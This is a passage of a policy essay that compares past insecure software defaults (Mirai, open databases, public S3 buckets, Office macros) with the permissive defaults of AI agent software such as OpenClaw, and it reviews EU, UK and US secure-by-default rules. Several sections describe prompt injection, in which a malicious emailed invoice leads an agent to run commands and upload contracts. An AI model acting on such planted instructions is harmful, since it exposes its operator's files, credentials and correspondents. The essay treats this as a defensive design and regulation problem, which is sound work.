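Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and reached a peak of about 600,000. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, temporarily crippling the security news site Krebs on Security, the hosting company OVH, and Dyn, which ran part of the internet's address system. OVH reported an attack of more than a terabit per second, then the largest on public record, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*.

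Mirai mostly harmed people other than the owners of infected cameras, so the owners had little reason to act. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, and the device could be infected again. Many of the devices also had no practical way to receive updates, so their makers could not change the default settings that way, as Microsoft had done with Service Pack 2.

eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the number of infections fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Laws against shared passwords came later and cannot explain the fall. Since January 2020, California has required makers either to give each connected device its own password or to make the owner set a new one before first use, and the United Kingdom banned universal default passwords in consumer devices in April 2024. A unique password makes a fixed list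 like Mirai's useless, but it protects only devices that makers sell under the new rules. There is no good before-and-after measurement of either law's effect, and one would be hard to make, because old cameras stay in use for years and attackers have added software flaws to their methods.

Antonakakis and colleagues argue that makers of these devices had ignored practices that the software industry had developed over two decades in response to desktop worms. By 2016, experienced engineers had long known that weakly protected network services were dangerous, but that knowledge had not reached companies that mainly sold cameras.

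### Databases without a login

MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch store data for other programs, such as the customer records behind a website. By default, all three originally let anyone who could connect read, change or delete everything. Redis's developers designed it for trusted programs on a private network, where a password seemed unnecessary. With no login to set up, a developer could also start using any of the three within minutes. Elasticsearch's maker had a commercial reason too, because it sold the login feature as a paid extra until 2019.

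In January 2017, attackers began wiping open MongoDB databases and leaving notes that demanded payment in bitcoin. Researchers who kept a public tally counted more than 27,000 wiped databases within about two weeks. Many of the attackers had not kept a copy of the data, so victims who paid them got nothing back. Attackers then targeted Elasticsearch servers.

Yet MongoDB had changed part of its default nearly three years earlier. From version 2.6, in April 2014, its official packages for the main Linux families listened only on loopback. Existing installations kept the old default, as did new ones set up by some other methods. Operators who needed to connect from a second machine often changed the setting to allow it without adding a password. MongoDB extended the loopback default to all its packages in version 3.6, at the end of 2017.

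Redis adopted a stricter rule, called protected mode, in version 3.2 in May 2016. If nobody has set a password or chosen an address for the server to listen on, it refuses connections from other machines and replies with instructions for fixing the problem. Similarly, OpenClaw's gateway now refuses to start on an outside address without a login. Elasticsearch began listening only on the loopback address by default in 2015, but it didn't turn on logins and encryption by default until version 8.0, in February 2022.

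Old and misconfigured installations were still easy to find six years after the first change to MongoDB's packages. In July 2020, an automated attack that researchers named Meow wiped nearly 4,000 databases, mostly Elasticsearch and MongoDB, and left no ransom demand. The same month, the news site ZDNet reported that another attacker had left ransom notes on about 22,900 MongoDB databases, roughly 47% of those reachable over the internet.

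### Amazon storage that customers opened by accident

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Unlike the other cases, new buckets were private even in the early years. The default was weak because a single setting could make a bucket public, and no safeguard prevented this. Amazon allowed public buckets because many customers used S3 to publish images and other files for websites.

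Some of the settings were confusing. One option gave access to "authenticated users", which meant anyone with an Amazon cloud account, but a customer could easily take it to mean people in the same company. In June 2017, the security company UpGuard found that a contractor for the Republican Party had left data on about 198 million American voters in a public bucket, and researchers reported many similar leaks that year.

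Amazon first tried warning customers whose storage buckets were open to the public. It emailed them in July 2017, and that November it added a prominent label to those buckets in its control panel. A year later it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides others to keep a bucket private. In April 2023 Amazon turned it on by default for all new buckets, though it was already the default for those created through the control panel.

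A customer who wants a public bucket now has to turn off the block and then grant access, so one careless click can no longer make a bucket public. Existing buckets kept their old settings. Amazon has not published figures on how much the change reduced leaks, and counts of public buckets would be hard to interpret because some are public on purpose.

### Office macros and the button that enabled them

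A macro is a small program inside a document, and it runs with the rights of whoever opens the document. Companies use macros for jobs such as filling in monthly reports. Attackers have sent malicious macros by email since at least 1999, when the Melissa virus spread through Word files.

For many years Office opened these files with macros off and displayed a yellow bar with a button to enable them, which was in effect an approval prompt. Attackers learned to write documents that told the reader to click the button, for instance by claiming that the text was encrypted or came from a newer version of Word. Microsoft kept the button because companies depended on macros and often sent them to one another.

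In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button that enabled them. Office would identify these files by a label that Windows attaches to downloads to record where they came from. People who needed a blocked macro could still unblock the file in its properties or keep it in a trusted location, but this took several deliberate steps.

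The new default began to reach users that spring. Microsoft withdrew it in early July after complaints and said little publicly until customers noticed. About two weeks later, on 20 July, it resumed the change with clearer instructions for users and administrators. The pause shows how much pressure a software maker faces when a safer default interrupts paid work.

The email security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros in attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, their use of shortcut files and containers such as disk images rose by about 175%. A file inside a disk image often lost the label that recorded its origin, so Office did not recognise it as coming from the internet. By early 2023, some attackers were using OneNote files instead.

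These percentages start from different totals, so they do not show whether attacks fell overall. Most of the period came before the block reached ordinary users, which suggests that attackers responded to the announcement as well as to the new setting. Still, Microsoft had closed a route that attackers had used for over twenty years, forcing them to find less familiar ones.

### Slow corrections and long-lived installations

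The starting dates below are a matter of judgement, because smaller attacks usually came before the famous ones.

| Insecure default | Large-scale harm | Default changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows web server installed | July 2001 | April 2003 | Under 2 years |
| Windows XP firewall off | August 2003 | August 2004 | 1 year |
| Shared device passwords | September 2016 | January 2020 in California, April 2024 in the UK | Over 3 years, over 7 years |
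| MongoDB open to the network | January 2017 | April 2014 for the main Linux packages, late 2017 for the rest | Partly before the attacks |
| Elasticsearch without a login | January 2017 | February 2022 | 5 years |
| No block on public S3 buckets | June 2017 | April 2023 | Nearly 6 years |
| Internet macros behind one click | March 1999 | July 2022 | 23 years |

How long a company took to change an insecure default seems to depend mostly on who wanted to keep it. Microsoft removed the web server fairly quickly, and few people missed it because they had never known it was there. It took more than two decades to block macros, which many companies used in their daily work. Amazon's customers had a legitimate use for public buckets, and Elasticsearch's maker had a commercial reason to keep the old default.

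Warnings alone worked poorly. Most owners of computers infected with Code Red had not patched them by the end of July 2001, even after weeks of news coverage. XP users had a firewall but left it off, and people who opened malicious documents clicked past the yellow warning bar. There is better evidence that changing defaults works, but it is limited. Infection rates were much lower on XP computers with Service Pack 2, but the figures don't separate the firewall's effect from that of the other changes in the update. For the other cases, there are little more than partial counts.

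Every correction mainly protected new installations, and old ones stayed in use for years. Attackers also adapted. Rains reports that classic email worms fell from 95% of the malware found in email in the first half of 2006 to 49% in the second half, while phishing and malicious web frames became more common. A safer default closes one route but attackers turn to others, which is a reason to measure total harm as well as the attacks the default was meant to prevent.

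### Where agents resemble these cases

The exposed gateways and MCP servers resemble the databases of 2017. In both cases, developers assumed that only trusted machines could connect, and operators then moved the software to rented servers that anyone could connect to. Early reports probably overstated both problems for similar reasons. During Code Red's second outbreak, researchers saw about two million infected addresses in two weeks but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes, because providers kept giving the same computers new addresses. They concluded that address counts become unreliable after about a day. A count of OpenClaw installations that adds up several days of scans may be too high for the same reason.

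Old agent installations also persist. In February 2026, for example, many OpenClaw control pages still carried the project's earlier names. An outdated hosting template may have been the cause. If so, it recreated the old defaults each time someone used it, as the original Windows XP disc did.

Agent makers can update their software within days, which gives them an advantage over Microsoft in 2004. OpenClaw, for example, tightened its gateway's login in the same week that scans drew attention to it. But a quick update can also loosen a setting, as OpenClaw's April release did with approval prompts. Among the five historical cases, only Microsoft responded to a surge of attention by making the same product less strict by default, when it briefly retreated on macros.

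This history is a good reason to require a login on any agent service that other machines can reach, since almost nobody wants strangers to control their agent.

### Where the comparison fails

The precedent from earlier software is weaker for shell commands and account access, because people install agents to get them. Microsoft could switch off an unused web server without taking anything away from an office worker, but an agent cannot sort invoices without access to files and mail. Makers therefore have to narrow this access instead of removing it. The exceptions in the XP firewall offer a partial model, since Windows opened a port for one named program and closed it afterwards. An agent could similarly be given access to one folder for one job. However, it is easier for an operator to name the program that needs a port than to name the files and accounts that an open-ended request will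 need.

Code Red and Slammer needed software flaws, and a firewall could stop them by blocking traffic that the computer had not requested. The invoice agent requests its own email, so a malicious invoice arrives through a connection that the operator wants and the firewall allows. The model can then follow the invoice's instructions even if the mail program has no flaws.

Office macros are the closest parallel, because they also put instructions inside an ordinary document and run with the reader's permissions. But a macro is a separate part of the file, so Office can leave it out and still show the text. No program can reliably remove every harmful instruction from English text without changing the meaning. A label showing where a file came from would still help, because an agent could lose access to commands or outgoing mail after reading a labelled file. However, an assistant that handles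 mail all day would then be restricted most of the time.

Finally, one agent can have access to accounts that used to be separate. An open MongoDB server exposed only its own data, and a camera infected with Mirai could attack other computers but normally had no access to its owner's email. The coding agent on the laptop described earlier had nine credentials, including ones for payments and payslips. Restarting a camera removed Mirai from its memory, but restarting the laptop would not cancel a stolen token, so its owner would have to work out which credentials the attacker had copied and replace each one.

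## Whether the maker or the operator should carry the burden

OpenClaw's maintainers think the person who installs an agent should decide how tightly to confine it. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and many of its allies think makers should ship software that is safe before anyone changes a setting. From December 2027, European law will require this, with wide exceptions for free software.

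### One trusted operator for each gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a page in the project's autumn 2026 documentation, limits support to gateways used by "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". People who might attack one another need separate gateways, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines, because anyone who can message an agent can also use its tools.

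The permissive command policy follows from this. If the computer's owner is the only person giving instructions, an approval prompt mostly makes them confirm what they just requested. In the post introducing its automatic reviewer, OpenClaw added the principle that the software should protect people "without taking away operator choice".

The maintainers are right that the operator knows things the maker cannot. An agent may run on a spare computer with nothing on it, where approval prompts and a sandbox would add little, or on a laptop with access to the company's accounts. Wang and colleagues found that every product in their survey relies on the user for some security decisions. They argue that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and that even a perfect model could not supply the missing information.

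The argument that operators can choose their own settings is weaker, because they can loosen a strict default as freely as they can tighten a loose one. In the same post, the maintainers say running without prompts is useful "only when the surrounding environment is already trusted." Yet it is the default on every new installation, whether or not the operator's environment is trusted.

### What "conservative defaults" covers

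In November 2026, OpenClaw's main security page began, "OpenClaw ships with conservative defaults," and told operators they were "in good shape" if they kept those defaults. Its September page on the trust boundary says that sandboxing is off and that commands run on the host without prompts. Both pages are accurate, but they describe different settings.

| What the setting controls | Default on an ordinary installation | Strict or loose |
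|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same machine | Strict |
| Direct messages from unknown senders | On most channels, the sender gets a pairing code and the agent ignores the message | Strict |
| Group chats | Only for those on a list, usually when someone mentions the agent | Strict |
| Shell commands | Run on the host without a prompt | Loose |
| Sandbox | Off | Loose |
| Outgoing messages | The agent can write to other conversations and through other messaging services | Loose |
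| Access to other conversations | An unsandboxed agent can read every session on the gateway | Loose |

The strict settings limit who can give the agent instructions, and the loose ones determine what it can do after accepting them. "Conservative" fairly describes only the first group. The November page lists container images and a few workspace chat services as exceptions, but not the sandbox or the command policy, so a new operator could easily think the claim covers those too. In September, OpenClaw did tell companies that they had to configure stricter protection themselves.

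### When the agent reads strangers' messages

A pairing code blocks a stranger who messages the invoice agent on Telegram, but not one who emails the operator an invoice. Even with only one operator, the agent reads text written by other people.

OpenClaw's threat model tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the possible damage. The default settings handle the first step well but do very little about the last, so the maintainers' own advice is a good argument against them. OpenClaw also marks outside content as untrusted before the model reads it, but this helps only if the model follows the marking.

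When a team of five shares an agent, an attack sent by a stranger to any member's mailbox could reach the agent's tools and, by default, the conversations of all five people. Even if the members trust each other completely, each is exposed to everyone who writes to any of them.

The one-operator model works as a rule about sharing, since two rival companies should not use the same gateway. It also works for an agent that reads only what its operator has written. But it can't justify unchecked commands for an agent that reads mail or web pages, as many people install one to do. The operator also can't accept the risk for everyone else. The mailbox contains other people's messages, and the laptop may hold an employer's access keys, but neither the correspondents nor the employer chose the settings.

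### How the default affects what counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. No patch will end prompt injection, so without this rule the maintainers could get a new report for every new wording of the same trick.

Under this rule, a product can reduce its count of vulnerabilities by shipping with fewer protections switched on. Suppose two operators receive the same malicious invoice, and both of their agents upload the contracts. The first operator had turned on the sandbox, and the agent got through a gap in it. The maintainers would treat that gap as a vulnerability and fix it. The second operator had kept the defaults, so the agent had no protection to get past, and the maintainers would close the report even though the same files were lost.

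The European Union's new product security law defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, according to the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. An insecure default could fall under that definition, just as the CVE list counts PraisonAI's missing login as a vulnerability.

OpenClaw's rule may still be a sensible way to sort bug reports, because researchers can see from it which problems the maintainers will treat as bugs. But a setting with no bugs can still be a bad default.

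### Why governments want makers to set safe defaults

The fullest statement of the opposing view is CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, written with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in more than a dozen countries. The second edition, from October 2023, also covers AI software. The agencies define a product as secure by default if it resists common attacks as shipped, without extra work or charges. They write, "The complexity of security configuration should not be a customer problem."

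Their main argument is that if the maker secures the default once, every customer benefits. When a maker instead ships an insecure default with a hardening guide (instructions for making it safer), every customer has to find, understand and apply the guide. Some guides are hard to find, and others assume expert knowledge.

The agencies also object when makers respond to a break-in by pointing out that the customer had not enabled a feature. They want the maker to explain whether the feature would have prevented the break-in and, if so, to consider turning it on for everyone at no charge.

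They propose replacing hardening guides with "loosening guides". The product ships with strict settings, and the guide explains how to relax each one and the risk of doing so. For OpenClaw, such a guide might start with the sandbox on and explain the three restrictions an operator has to lift before the agent can install software. People would then read the guide when they needed something to work, which is a much stronger motive than a general wish to be safe.

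The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies admit that smaller makers may struggle to follow it. They also say the burden should not fall "solely" on customers, which leaves customers with some of it.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced separate guidance on agents, written with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It asks developers to give each agent its own identity, prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and build in fail-safe defaults that limit how far damage can spread. OpenClaw's default installation conflicts with much of this because the agent runs under the operator's account with no containment.

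The 2026 guidance, however, puts less of the burden for defaults on makers than the 2023 guidance did. Its "Secure by default" section addresses both vendors and operators, and is mainly about agents that stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. The agencies don't specify whether an agent should ship with its sandbox on.

The advice to restrict agents to non-sensitive tasks is meant for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it suits home users poorly. Most people's mail is sensitive, so an assistant restricted in this way could not read it. The advice is safe, but it amounts to telling people not to use a personal assistant for its main purpose.

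### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires makers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", protect them from unauthorised access and limit their attack surfaces. The rule on defaults has one exception, for a tailor-made product whose maker and business customer have agreed otherwise. Authorities can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

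In December 2026 the duty to ship secure defaults is still a year away.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Secure defaults and the other main requirements apply |

Products already on the market by the last date are exempt from the main requirements until their makers substantially modify them. A software update can count as a substantial modification if it increases cybersecurity risk. OpenClaw loosened a default in April 2026, and a commercial maker that did the same after the last date could bring an older product under the Act. The maker would not then have to make the whole product comply, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance.

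The Act contains 51 definitions but does not define "secure by default", and the duty depends on the maker's own assessment of the risks. A maker could try to argue that running commands without prompts is secure for one trusted operator.

That argument would probably fail. The requirements cover a product's intended use and conditions the maker can reasonably foresee, including how people are likely to use it. Any maker can foresee that people will let a personal assistant read mail from strangers. Orrick adds that, under the Commission's guidance, a maker can't justify a risk by citing its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or the cost of a remedy. But no court can have applied the duty to an agent yet, and most makers will assess their own products. The Act has stricter procedures for some products, such as browsers, password managers and smart home assistants, but its list has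 no category for agents.

The Act covers software that people install, but usually not a service that runs only on the provider's computers. It probably covers Claude Code and Codex when they run on a user's machine, but may not cover a cloud agent that people open in a browser. If an installed product depends on remote processing that its maker developed, the Act covers that processing too.

A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A commercial maker might have to compensate someone whose agent deleted their family photographs if a court decided that the default made the product defective.

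### Free and open-source agents

The Cyber Resilience Act covers only software supplied as part of a commercial activity, so how it treats a free agent depends on who publishes the agent and how they earn money.

| Who supplies the free software | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| An individual who gives it away and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act |
| An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use, without monetising it | Light duties as an "open-source software steward", with no fines |
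| Anyone who charges for the software or uses it to make money from other products or services | A manufacturer's full duties |
| A company that builds it into a product it sells | Full duties for the whole product, including checks on the free component |

Donations don't normally make a project commercial, and according to Orrick, selling optional support separately doesn't either. An organisation that offers a free and a paid version has only a steward's duties for the free one.

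The Act therefore treats projects differently according to their income, not how many people their defaults expose. If OpenClaw's maintainers earn nothing from the software, they can probably keep their defaults after 2027. A company that sold small computers with OpenClaw installed could not simply copy those defaults, because it would be responsible for the whole product. Heavy legal duties could discourage volunteers from publishing useful software, which is a good reason for the exemption. But the exemption also covers the best-documented case of insecure agent defaults.

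The Commission's guidance on these questions is not legally binding. Orrick reports that the Commission adopted it on 27 July 2026, but cyberresilienceact.eu describes it as an approved draft that still needs formal adoption once all the translations are ready.

### The United Kingdom's product security rules

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that can connect to a network, such as cameras and routers. Its regulations ban universal default passwords and require makers to publish a contact for security reports and state how long they will provide security updates.

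These rules cover software that comes installed on a device or that the device needs to work. They exempt ordinary desktop and laptop computers, except those designed only for children under 14. An agent downloaded to a laptop is therefore outside the rules. A device sold with an agent on it could be covered, but the rules would not require its maker to provide a sandbox or approval prompts.

In May 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice that sets out secure-by-default principles for software vendors to follow. British operators may benefit more from the EU's rules, because a maker that tightens its defaults for the EU has little reason to keep a looser version for the UK alone.

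### Six remedies and how they fail

Makers have several ways to deal with a risky setting, and most of them leave some of the work to the operator.

| Remedy | Who has to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening guide | Each operator finds, understands and applies it | Many never learn that it exists, and attackers can read it as a list of weak points |
| Audit command | Each operator runs it and acts on the results | Nobody runs it, or it treats the loose default as normal |
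| Warning | The maker displays it and each operator responds | People get used to it and click past it |
| Setting with "dangerous" in its name | The maker names it, and the operator has to choose it | It gives no warning if the default is already loose |
| Locked company policy | One administrator sets it for all staff | It does not reach home users or staff who use their own computers |
| Changed default | The maker changes it once | Old installations may keep the earlier setting, and some people switch the new one off |

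A hardening guide protects only the operators who know about it, read it and apply it correctly. If half of operators know about the guide, half of those read it and 80% of the readers apply it correctly, only 20% of operators would be protected. The assumed rates are invented but fairly generous.

OpenClaw's audit command shortens the process because it can fix some problems automatically. OpenClaw describes it as a way to find out whether an installation has "drifted" from the defaults. That is useful for settings that are strict by default, such as the listening address. But the sandbox is off by default, so leaving it off is not drift. OpenClaw also states that the audit ordinarily lists one loose default, access to other agents' sessions, as information rather than as a warning. A second command shows where commands will run and under which restrictions, which is more helpful to an operator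 who knows to run it.

Putting the word "dangerous" in the name of a risky setting is a good idea, because an operator who copies the setting from a website at least sees the word. OpenClaw does this for the override that lets a sandbox share folders outside the usual locations. Running with no sandbox at all is much riskier, but it has no such name because the operator never has to choose it. The value for running every command without asking also lacks the word and is called "full".

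CISA and its partners recommend repeated alerts, like a car's seat belt chime, but acknowledge the danger of alert fatigue. The chime works partly because fastening the belt takes a second and stops the noise. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox takes much longer, so many operators would probably try to silence the alert first.

Locked policies suit companies, and OpenAI uses them to restrict its own staff. A policy can also revoke permissions that have built up over time. Wang and colleagues found only two products that offered any way to narrow access: OpenClaw and Cursor, which does so through an administrator's policy. But a locked policy requires an administrator, which a person running an assistant on a home computer does not have.

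Changing the default is the only one of the six that protects people who do nothing, as Microsoft, Amazon and the database makers eventually found. The maker then has to deal with complaints when existing setups break. OpenClaw could start by turning on its automatic reviewer by default, which would be easier than turning on the sandbox because the reviewer already exists and does not need Docker.

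### How many operators harden an installation?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many operators harden an agent after installing it. CISA and its partners write that many organisations are unaware of hardening guides but give no figure, and the survey by Wang and colleagues has no data on this either.

The closest evidence is that 38% of coding-agent users had a sandbox (Prasakis) and under 5% of Word users had changed any setting (Spool). The 38% is probably too high for operators in general, since some products have a sandbox on by default. The 5% is probably too low, because an agent's operator has more reason to look at the settings. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two.

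Makers could narrow this range. The 2023 guidance asks them to test whether customers apply hardening guides correctly and to publish anonymised results. Anthropic has published figures on how many Claude Code users loosen their permissions. If OpenClaw published how many installations have the sandbox on, even using only data that users volunteered, that would be the best evidence for or against the claim that operators can protect themselves.

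### Would people just turn strict defaults off?

The best argument against strict defaults is that people may respond by removing all protection. An operator who would have accepted a few sensible limits may turn off every check for good if the defaults block ordinary work. Others may switch to a less strict product. Anthropic's figures make this a serious concern, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks bypassed when the product still asked a person for approval by default.

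An example with invented losses shows when the objection holds. Suppose an agent causes an expected loss of 10 units a year with no protection, 3 with moderate protection and 1 with strict protection.

| Default | What operators do | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 38% turn on moderate protection | 7.3 |
| Moderate protection | 10% switch it off | 3.7 |
| Strict protection | 40% switch it off | 4.6 |

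In this example the strict default does worse than the moderate one because too many people switch it off. It would do better than the moderate one if fewer than 30% did, and worse than no protection only if more than about 70% did, which is far above anything in Anthropic's figures. Even if another 20% of the moderate default's users moved to a product with no protection, the average loss for the whole group would rise to 5.1, still well below 7.3.

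The example assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose. The people who switch protection off may be the heaviest users, with the most accounts connected, which would make the loose default look less bad.

Makers can design strict defaults that cause operators less trouble. A sandbox, for example, can remove most permission prompts. Makers can also let operators relax one restriction at a time, as the Windows XP firewall did, and make a full bypass expire at the end of the session, so that an operator who turns off the protections in frustration does not leave the agent unprotected indefinitely.

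Better design is less effective at stopping people from switching to a product with looser defaults. If only one maker tightens its defaults, it may lose customers to its competitors, which is a good reason for a legal minimum that applies to all makers. The Cyber Resilience Act will set one for commercial agents in the EU from December 2027. It will not apply to free agents that nobody monetises, so people who dislike the new defaults will still be able to switch to an agent without them.
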